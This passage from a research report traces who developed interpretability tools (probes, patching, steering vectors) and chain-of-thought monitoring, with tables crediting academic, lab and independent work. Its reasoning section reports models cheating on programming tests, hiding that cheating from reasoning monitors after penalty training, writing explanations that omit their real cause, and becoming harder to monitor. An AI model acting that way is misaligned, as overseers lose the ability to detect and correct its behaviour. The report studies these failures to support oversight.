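| 2024 | Gao and colleagues: sparse autoencoders for GPT-4 | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2025 | Anthropic: attribution graphs | Lab | Alignment | Attested by participants |

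## Probes, activation patching and steering vectors

Researchers who already have a concept in mind, such as whether a statement is true, can study it with simpler tools than sparse autoencoders. A probe tests whether a model's activations contain information about the concept. Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause an output, and a steering vector changes the activations to change the model's behavior.

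University researchers and alignment researchers both worked on these tools, and some academics have accused alignment researchers of renaming or rediscovering older work. If they are right, tracing the tools by their current names would credit the wrong people.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. To make one that recognises true statements, researchers run a language model on statements they have labelled true or false and save the activations from one layer. They then fit

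$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight per activation and b is an offset. The function σ, which also appears in DPO's loss, turns any score into a probability. If h is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −1) and b is −0.5, the score is 1.5 and the probe gives an 82 percent chance that the statement is true. Training changes only w and b, and leaves the language model as it was.

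In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio of the University of Montreal named these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. They put probes at 17 points in ResNet-50, a network that recognises objects in photographs. The error rate was 99 percent for a probe on the input, 94 percent after the first block of layers, and 31 percent after the last. A later layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than an earlier one, so the falling error shows that the network was rearranging the information into a form that a simple classifier could use.

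They acknowledged that Grégoire Montavon and colleagues had started from a similar idea in 2011. By 2016, language researchers were also testing what networks encode about grammar, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research on language models.

A probe can succeed even if the network has not learned the concept. Alain and Bengio found that the random, untrained layers of a network for recognising handwritten digits were enough to cut a probe's error from 8 to 2 percent. A probe can also find information that has no effect on the network's output, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues showed with a small constructed network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

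Neither problem matters much if a probe is only used for detection. A probe that reliably detects harmful requests is useful whether or not the model relies on the same information. Probes also need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, which helps explain why Google DeepMind had put some into working systems by July 2026. *LPASS* (2025) notes that researchers have also used probes to study hallucinations and reduce sycophancy.

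### The logit lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found a way to read a language model's activations without training a classifier. The largest GPT-2 model represents each word piece as 1,600 numbers, which its 48 layers modify in turn. A final step converts these numbers into scores, called logits, for all 50,257 word pieces in the vocabulary. Nostalgebraist's method, the logit lens, applies this step to the output of an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

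The blogger tried this on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", one of the model's earlier predictions was "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor"), which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive". Predictions in the early layers were often nonsense or merely the right part of speech, and later layers refined them.

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist wrote that they had not seen the observation made elsewhere, and warned that the logit lens shows only part of what is going on. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify the lens as a kind of probe and note that critics find it a largely incomplete causal explanation. The post is still the clearest case in this report of an unpaid writer contributing a tool that other researchers adopted.

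### Activation patching

Patching tests causes directly. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example with three runs of a model:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activations at one layer and one word with those saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

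If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the replaced activations were enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Researchers usually repeat the third run for every layer and word to find where the difference matters.

The statistical idea behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on their health from its effect through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, most of them at Harvard, used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2. They treated the network's internal components as mediators, like the aspirin.

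After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find out how much of this change passes through one component, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the component to the value it would have had with "man":

$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{\text{ratio for "nurse" with the component's "man" value}}{\text{ratio for "nurse"}} - 1$$

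In a related test on pronouns, the researchers changed attention heads, the components that move information between words. Changing 10 of the 144 heads in a small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them.

Geiger and colleagues, at Stanford, used the same kind of swap to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers suspect that it adds the first two before adding the third. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the first sum with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If they are right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3, or 12. If every such swap gives the predicted result, Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a faithful but simplified description of it.

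In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 recalls facts. They added random noise to the model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, so that it no longer reliably answered "Seattle". They then restored one set of activations at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the set in layer 15 at the last word piece of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. They used these findings to edit facts, for example making the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

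*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) then introduced path patching, which follows an effect along the connections between components. Its researchers, mostly at the non-profit Redwood Research, used it to find the group of components that GPT-2 uses to predict "Mary" as the next word in a sentence. They reported that their explanation still failed the hardest tests.

Patching shows that an activation matters in a particular comparison, but it does not explain everything the model is doing. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out that the results depend on which prompts researchers compare, how they corrupt the input and how they measure the output. The claim in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that patching allows "definitive causal claims" is therefore too strong.

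### Steering vectors

The simplest way to make a steering vector is to run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. Researchers then add the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength c, while the model processes a new prompt:

$$h' = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

Here h is the model's normal activations at one layer, and h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two contrasting prompts. Subtracting h₋ from h₊ removes most of what the prompts share and leaves what distinguishes them. Suppose a layer's activations are just two numbers, and that "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (1, 2). The difference is (2, −1). If c is 5, adding 5 times this difference to activations of (0, 4) gives (10, −1).

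Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, steered the largest GPT-2 model by adding vectors to its activations. Given "I hate you because", the model normally continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". They then took its activations for "Love", subtracted those for "Hate", multiplied the difference by 5 and added it just before layer 6. The model now continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When they added a vector for weddings at the most effective layer, more than 90 percent of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 percent without it.

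Other results were less striking. On OPT, a larger model, steering lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text less fluent. The researchers also spent an hour trying to find a vector that made GPT-2 speak French, without success.

Adding and subtracting meanings was an older idea. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Microsoft represented words as lists of numbers and showed that taking the list for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives something close to the list for "queen". By 2016 researchers were making faces in generated images smile by adding a "smile vector".

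Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, applied the idea inside a language model and introduced the name "steering vector". Two of the three worked at the Allen Institute for AI. For each target sentence, they searched for a vector that would make a small GPT-2 write it, and the model did so almost perfectly. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews and for 100 negative ones, and used the difference between the two averages to change a review's tone. At sufficient strength, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Steering from positive to negative at moderate strength turned "the taste is excellent!" into repetitive text about a bitter taste.

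Their method needed a separate search for every sentence, while Turner and colleagues' method needed only two prompts. According to Turner and colleagues, Kenneth Li and others at Harvard independently developed a similar method in 2023. Li's group used probes to find attention heads that responded differently to true and false statements, then steered the model towards the truth.

Andy Zou and colleagues, at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and several universities, studied a wider range of such methods that year under the name "representation engineering". Nina Panickssery and colleagues, including Turner, introduced contrastive activation addition. It averages the difference over many pairs of prompts, so that the peculiarities of any one pair matter less:

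$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{+,i} - h_{-,i}\right)$$

Steering is attractive mainly because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and usually needs less data than fine-tuning. Its effectiveness varies, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies how to predict when it will fail.

### Persona vectors and audits

In 2025 Anthropic researchers and outside collaborators applied the method to character traits. To make what they called a persona vector, an automated procedure starts from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and gets the model to write some responses that show the trait and others that do not. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait that appeared during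 fine-tuning, or use it to monitor the model for the trait. Later work extracted ten such vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, and added them together, much as Mikolov had done with word vectors.

Auditors can use the same operation to check a model. Anthropic in effect steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it suppressed the features that responded to suspicious situations. In March 2026 another group of researchers announced AuditBench, which compares auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. Their announcement links to the 2020 post on the logit lens, so researchers were still referring to the idea, although the link doesn't show how much the lens contributed.

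### Did alignment researchers rediscover academic work?

In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that safety researchers working on interpretability had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of work. One of his examples was contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method by Collin Burns and colleagues for finding out from a model's activations whether it takes a statement to be true. Casper thought "contrastive probing" would be a better name and complained that the paper did not engage with the literature on probes.

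Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how the two groups came to overlap. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI in 2020, while studying image networks. Most interpretability research on images at the time highlighted the pixels that mattered, and Olah wanted a name for work that explained a network's inner workings, a new approach for images. In 2021 he and several colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, which academics had been analysing with probes and similar tools for years.

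Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared results on forums and chat servers that many academics did not read. Some alignment researchers opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Popular introductions to the field often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. When Zou's paper came out, Yonatan Belinkov, who had worked on Vig's and Meng's papers, welcomed it but wrote that it failed to engage with about five years of earlier research.

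Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the academic side, so they are not neutral. But they thank Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading researcher on the other side, for discussing the paper with them, and they credit the newcomers with making the field popular.

Alignment researchers' aims may well call for different experiments, but they don't excuse leaving out relevant citations. Amodei hopes that looking inside models will help Anthropic block attempts to get around the models' safeguards and find out what dangerous knowledge they have, which is a different goal from learning how a network represents grammar. But the aims overlapped more than this contrast suggests, because Vig and colleagues were also studying behaviour that they considered harmful.

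Another reply is that mechanistic work has higher standards of evidence because it tries to explain how a network produces an answer, rather than just finding correlations. Nanda has also described the field as distinct in its culture and its approach to evidence. This reply is weaker, because Geiger and colleagues were already demanding causal evidence in 2021, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found that current mechanistic research rarely refers to causality. Some readers of Casper's post objected that he had exaggerated, or that describing an old idea in a new way can be valuable.

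### Checking the citations for patching

Activation patching has many names, which makes it a good test of who renamed these techniques. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention", "causal tracing", "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis" as other names for it. A footnote in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) attributes three of these to Geiger, Meng and Vig. Their teams were almost entirely academic, so academics did much of the renaming themselves.

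The papers also credit one another more than the accusation implies. Geiger and colleagues cite Vig's paper as one of only two others with a general method based on changing a network's internal values. Meng and colleagues credit Vig's paper for the idea of using mediation analysis.

The best evidence for the accusation is Nanda's 2022 guide to the field. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he attributed activation patching to Meng's paper there, although Vig's and Geiger's teams had both used the technique by 2020. But about a year later, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda called patching a variant of causal mediation analysis and cited Vig, Geiger and Meng.

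For patching, the accusation of renaming is fair but applies to both sides. The accusation of rediscovery mostly fails. These conclusions don't hold for every tool. Turner and colleagues did cite Subramani's paper, but good citation in patching papers doesn't answer Casper's complaint about missing citations in work on probes. Citations also show little about what newcomers learned from guides and forum posts.

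The two groups have since moved closer together. *Causal Abstraction*, a 2023 paper by Geiger and others, offered a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers. Christopher Potts, who had worked on the 2021 Stanford paper, wrote a discussion paper for the meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025).

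### Coding the events

The dispute is between communities, which do not match the sectors in the table. Casper was at a university when he criticised alignment researchers, but Burns and more than half of Zou's team were at universities too. So we cannot tell who rediscovered whose work by counting by sector.

Jesse Vig's motive is the hardest to classify. Reducing gender bias would count as alignment, but the table lists the paper as other science because its main purpose was to introduce a method of analysis. Vig did his part of the work at the Palo Alto Research Center, which counts as a lab here. The Allen Institute counts as independent, as it does for *Tulu 3*, and so does the biotechnology company where Subramani's other co-author worked. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme count as lab researchers. The split for contrastive activation addition is approximate because some of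 its authors changed jobs around that time.

The table leaves out path patching, which refines an existing method, and Burns's probe. Each link is to later work in the same line of research. Universities account for about 6.3 of the 12 events, independent researchers for 3.4 and labs for 2.3.

| Year | Event | Sector | Motive | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Mikolov and colleagues: arithmetic with word vectors | Lab | Capability | Cited |
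| 2016 | Alain and Bengio: linear probes | Academic | Other science | Cited |
| 2020 | nostalgebraist: the logit lens | Independent | Other science | Cited |
| 2020 | Vig and colleagues: mediation analysis of GPT-2 | Mixed (8 academic authors, 1 lab) | Other science | Cited |
| 2021 | Geiger and colleagues: causal abstraction | Academic | Other science | Cited |
| 2022 | Meng and colleagues: causal tracing of facts | Academic | Other science | Cited |
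| 2022 | Subramani and colleagues: steering vectors found by search | Independent | Capability | Cited |
| 2023 | Turner and colleagues: steering vectors from two prompts | Mixed (5 independent authors, 1 academic, 1 lab) | Alignment | Shared people |
| 2023 | Kenneth Li and colleagues: steering towards truthful answers | Academic | Alignment | Cited |
| 2023 | Zou and colleagues: representation engineering | Mixed (about 12 academic authors, 9 independent) | Alignment | Cited |
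| 2023 | Panickssery and colleagues: contrastive activation addition | Mixed (about 3 academic authors, 3 lab) | Alignment | Cited |
| 2025 | Anthropic and collaborators: persona vectors | Mixed (2.5 lab authors, 1.5 independent, 1 academic) | Alignment | Cited |

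## Reading a model's written reasoning

Besides using probes and sparse autoencoders to read a model's activations, researchers can read the reasoning that many current models write in ordinary language before they answer. They call this text a chain of thought. People or other AI models can check it for mistakes, or for signs that a model is about to do something it shouldn't. Written reasoning began as a way to get better answers, and players of a computer game were among the first to use it.

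### How the technique works

*How AI is learning to think in secret* (Andresen, 2026) suggests trying to multiply 8,734 by 6,892 in your head. Most people can't, but it is easy on paper, where they can write down 8,734 × 7,000 = 61,138,000 and 8,734 × 108 = 943,272, then subtract to get 60,194,728. A language model has a similar problem because it does a limited amount of computation for each word piece it writes. If it writes the two intermediate results first, it can read them back and only has to subtract.

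A model's written reasoning can also help someone who is checking the model. For example, a model told to repair a program so that it passes its tests may produce code that looks normal, while its reasoning contains a plan to pass the tests without repairing anything. The reader, or monitor, is usually another language model. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one advanced AI agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning.

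A monitor can miss bad behaviour or raise false alarms, so a good measure has to reflect both. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released code for the measure OpenAI uses, which multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless cases.

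### From AI Dungeon to Google

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. In mid-2020 its developer added a version that ran on GPT-3. OpenAI gave only selected users direct access to GPT-3, so curious people tried the model through the game. According to Andresen, anonymous posters on the message board 4chan found that if they asked GPT-3 to show its work first, it could solve maths problems it had been failing.

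Andresen dates the discovery to late 2020, but a related experiment appeared that July in *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A user got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. GPT-3 first helped split the task into steps. One copy then picked out the first number on the list while another kept a running total, though it struggled with large sums. This is closer to Christiano's amplification, which the title seems to refer to, than to a single model writing out its reasoning.

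Experiments inside the game were hard to interpret. One reader tried a similar question and got a much worse answer. Nick Walton, who created the game, warned that the first response to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2 (nickwalton00, 2020). The company behind the game did this to stop people from using it as a back door to GPT-3. But the company also found written reasons useful. According to *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities*, people usually taught GPT-3 a task by showing it examples of inputs and outputs. The company put a reason between each input and its output, and GPT-3 then wrote its own reason before answering.

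Academic-style papers followed in 2021. In February, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, who worked outside universities and AI companies, published one on writing prompts for GPT-3. They argued that some questions are too hard for a model to answer immediately, and suggested having it split the problem into steps. In November, Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google trained models to write intermediate results on what they called a scratchpad. This helped the models add long numbers and predict what short programs would do.

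In January 2022 Jason Wei, who had also worked on FLAN, and colleagues at Google showed that a large model could write out its reasoning without extra training. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model imitated them. This method, which they named chain-of-thought prompting, raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of school maths problems from 18 to 57 percent. Smaller models gained little or nothing. A few months later Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, mostly at the University of Tokyo, found that the examples were often unnecessary, because adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt also produced large gains.

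In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind and Oxford trained a network to write out solutions to algebra problems before choosing an answer, and Wei's team credited them as pioneers. A 2026 Atlantic headline, "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning", therefore slightly overstates the players' role. The article is included in the writer Gwern's reading list, the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*. No citation or testimony seems to connect the 4chan players to Google's papers, so the two groups appear to have discovered the technique independently.

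### What Janus knew

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo writes that the independent researcher Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting over a year before it became mainstream. As he understands it, she did not publicise it widely because she worried about speeding up AI progress.

Ngo's account is probably right about what Janus knew. If the method became mainstream with Wei's paper in January 2022, she must have known about it by about the end of 2020, when AI Dungeon players were already using it. His account is weak evidence about why she kept quiet, because he gives no document and the story supports his argument that outsiders with few resources make sacrifices that powerful people don't. He has also retracted a claim from the same passage, that Dario Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on scaling. Janus's silence is unlikely to have delayed the method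 much, since the players were discussing it in public.

In a comment on Ngo's essay, a member of the research group ACS recalled a retreat in early 2023 where the group discussed giving language models a space to think, like a person with pen and paper. The group wrote nothing about these ideas because they seemed likely to advance capabilities. The commenter added that researchers get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and that ACS had trouble keeping people and getting funding.

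Companies also had commercial reasons for secrecy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 an internal project called RLSlow produced the company's first convincing results from training models to form their own chains of thought. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Part of this technique's history is therefore missing from published papers and known only from what participants chose to tell later.

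### From prompting to oversight

Alignment researchers soon took an interest in using this text to understand and oversee models. In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, offered prizes for stories in the style of AI Dungeon, annotated with the thoughts behind each passage, in the hope that models trained on them would be easier to understand. In August 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight" on LessWrong. A model would have to think out loud, and overseers would check its reasoning for deception. This would work only if the model used the written reasoning to reach its answer.

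Lanham then joined Anthropic and led a 2023 study of this condition, which researchers call faithfulness. The team cut a model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake into it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the reasoning. How much models relied on their reasoning varied widely by task, and on most tasks larger models relied on it less. The same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues, mainly at New York University, showed models examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

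Doubts about faithfulness have persisted. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a finding that a model performs almost as well with half of its reasoning steps removed. It also cites a position paper that urges researchers to stop calling this text "thinking".

These results matter less for hard tasks. A model that could answer immediately may write anything first, but one that needs the text as working memory has to put at least some of its real intermediate steps there. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95 percent of the main kinds of cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent. In December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also concluded that reading the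 reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

Baker's team also tried penalising the model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. After enough training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. The researchers therefore advised developers not to train directly against such a monitor. This limits the technique's usefulness, because a developer who uses the monitor to correct a model may no longer be able to rely on the monitor to detect cheating.

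*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has 41 authors from competing companies, non-profits, universities and government. They recommended more research and investment in monitoring models' written reasoning, alongside other safety methods. They also warned that monitorability might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

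The technique is fragile partly because of its origins. Developers train models to write out their reasoning because the models then solve more problems, so safety researchers got a valuable oversight tool without having to persuade anyone to build it. But if models can solve the same problems without writing, developers have less reason to keep the text.

### Reliability in late 2026

OpenAI was still fairly optimistic at the start of the year. Its March paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at controlling their written reasoning when asked, which made the text more trustworthy.

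Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported in September that safety researchers thought GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki of OpenAI, which built Astra, had co-written the 2025 position paper. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's system card, judged monitoring substantially less effective for Astra than for OpenAI's earlier Sol model. It reports that OpenAI attributed the change to greater capability and denied that the model's architecture or any training pressure on the reasoning was responsible.

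OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) complicates that explanation. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models that are better at basic text prediction can do more without written reasoning, but that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues called both abilities imperfect measures of how well monitoring works, but still concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collected further evidence for the link with text prediction and called on all the leading companies to publish their figures.

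AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The outlet also notes that models showed more control over their reasoning when explicitly asked to control it in tests, and that AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

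For now, a harmful plan in a model's written reasoning is a good reason to stop and investigate. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that the model has no such plan than it was a year ago, especially on tasks the model could have done without writing out its reasoning.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

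$$I(\text{reasoning}; \text{output}) = H(\text{output}) - H(\text{output} \mid \text{reasoning})$$

Here H is uncertainty in bits. If two outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the reasoning always leaves a reader 90 percent sure which one will follow, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits. The reward uses no monitor, which avoids the problem that Baker's team found. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less readable. Those models were artificial test cases, though, and a reader can predict an output well from reasoning that doesn't reveal the motive behind it.

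### Coding the events

The AI Dungeon players mostly wanted a better game, which fits none of the three motive codes well, so the table lists their motive as capability, the closest match. The table leaves out Janus because Ngo's recollection does not describe research that anyone could examine. Including her would add one independent event. The table also omits RLSlow, and the training of reasoning models belongs to the case on checkable rewards. Nye was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but did the scratchpad work at Google, so it counts as lab work.

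Each link is to later work in the same line of research. The position paper is linked to the 2026 studies because Korbak and Pachocki also worked on OpenAI's, and Joseph Bloom also worked on AISI's.

Labs account for about 6.1 of the 12 events, independent researchers for 4.2 and universities and public institutes for 1.7. Three of the events are proposals without a test: the institute's prizes, Lanham's post and the position paper. Without them, labs would have about 5.5 of nine events, independent researchers 2 and universities 1.5.

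| Year | Event | Sector | Motive | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ling and colleagues: written solutions to algebra problems | Mixed (3.5 lab authors, 0.5 academic) | Capability | Cited |
| 2020 | AI Dungeon players: asking GPT-3 to show its work | Independent | Capability | Resemblance only |
| 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell: prompts that split a problem into steps | Independent | Capability | Cited |
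| 2021 | Nye and colleagues: scratchpads | Lab | Capability | Cited |
| 2021 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute: prizes for visible thoughts | Independent | Alignment | Resemblance only |
| 2022 | Wei and colleagues: chain-of-thought prompting | Lab | Capability | Cited |
| 2022 | Kojima and colleagues: step-by-step reasoning without examples | Mixed (4 academic authors, 1 lab) | Capability | Cited |
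| 2022 | Lanham: overseeing externalised reasoning | Independent | Alignment | Shared people |
| 2023 | Turpin and colleagues: explanations that omit the real cause | Mixed (2.5 academic authors, 1.5 lab) | Alignment | Cited |
| 2023 | Lanham and colleagues: tests of faithfulness | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
| 2025 | Baker and colleagues: monitoring a reasoning model for cheating | Lab | Alignment | Cited |
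| 2025 | Korbak and colleagues: position paper on monitorability | Mixed (about 26 lab authors, 7.5 academic, 7.5 independent) | Alignment | Shared people |

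## How much came from academic, lab and independent work

The seven cases contain twelve events each, or 84 in all. If each author of a mixed work gets an equal share of the credit, labs account for 36.6 events, universities and public institutes for 36.0, and independent researchers for 11.4. The first two groups each account for a little over two fifths of the total, and independent researchers for about a seventh.

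| Case | Academic | Lab | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a reward from comparisons | 10.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Human feedback on language models | 3.6 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Direct preference optimization, AI feedback and checkable rewards | 4.3 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Debate | 5.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 4.8 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Probes, patching and steering | 6.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Reading written reasoning | 1.7 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
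| All seven | 36.0 | 36.6 | 11.4 |

We chose and coded the cases ourselves, so the totals describe our sample rather than the whole field. The gap between labs and universities is also too small to mean anything. If IBM's 1981 theory of alternation counted as academic work, universities would lead by more than one event.

The split varies widely between cases. The two cases on human feedback have nearly opposite splits, although they follow the same technique before and after it reached language models. Of the 11.4 events credited to independent researchers, 9.6 are in the last three cases, where most of the work was examining or prompting existing models rather than training them. Cost is the likely reason, since a blogger with a public model could invent the logit lens but could not have trained GPT-3 on human feedback.

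### Motive and stage

Only 43 of the 84 events had an alignment motive.

| | Events | Academic | Lab | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Motive** | | | | |
| Alignment | 43 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 6.4 |
| Capability | 27 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| Other science | 14 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| **Stage** | | | | |
| Founding idea, without a modern neural network | 28 | 19.1 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Use on a network with under a billion parameters | 18 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
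| Use on a language model with a billion or more | 38 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 6.2 |

Labs did 61 percent of the work that had an alignment motive, and universities did 62 percent of the work that had none. Universities also produced about two thirds of the founding ideas, while labs did more than half of the work on large models. So the typical academic contribution was something made for another purpose, such as a formula for ranking or a model of the visual cortex, that alignment researchers later used. A few stage codes are judgement calls, but changing them would not alter this pattern.

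Adoption, the last stage, has no row because it does not count as an event. Nearly all the known adopters are companies, and the main exception is the Allen Institute for AI. This is unsurprising, since only organisations that release models can put a technique into one, and it is weak evidence of who deserves credit for the technique.

### Papers and citations across the field

Universities publish far more safety research than companies. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, and universities and public institutes take eight of the top ten places. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, which average 90 citations each. The most prolific company has 363 articles, which average about 200 citations. Other companies' articles are cited much less. IBM's 241, for example, average 45 citations, fewer than those of MIT, Stanford or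 Berkeley.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities published 795 papers on safety and reliability and the companies published 383. The researchers split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, much as the event tables do. By this measure, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Their lead came from research on alignment and model testing, while universities had most of the citations on ethics and bias.

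Strauss and colleagues caution that citations do not measure originality, because companies often refine concepts that universities established. The totals also depend on a few famous papers. The InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from their data. The OpenAI papers they included, which could be on any aspect of generative AI, had 17,709 citations in total.

A 2026 count used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three main machine-learning conferences, and 2,328 were classed as AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though one of the conferences had not yet taken place that year. Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, so the three companies contributed to at most a tenth of them.

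Established safety organisations and funders had a part in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text was available. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside that community, presumably mostly at universities. But the count leaves out blog posts and company reports, where much lab and independent research appears.

Universities are far ahead on papers, a few companies are ahead on citations, and the two sectors are level in the event tables. The even split in the event tables makes sense, because tracing back from a finished technique picks out influential work, as counting citations does, but also finds old research that few people still cite.

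### Does safety research need the most capable models?

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a major reason it existed was the need to do safety research on "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. In 2026 a writer on LessWrong tested this argument on 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical AI safety.

The writer had GPT-5.6 Sol score how far each contribution's main result depended on frontier models:

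| Score | Meaning | Share of the 477 scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needed no experiments on AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | Weaker models were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the result | 32.9% |
| 4 | The result depended on a frontier model | 2.7% |

Of the 521 contributions, only 13 got the top score, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Another 44 had too little evidence to score.

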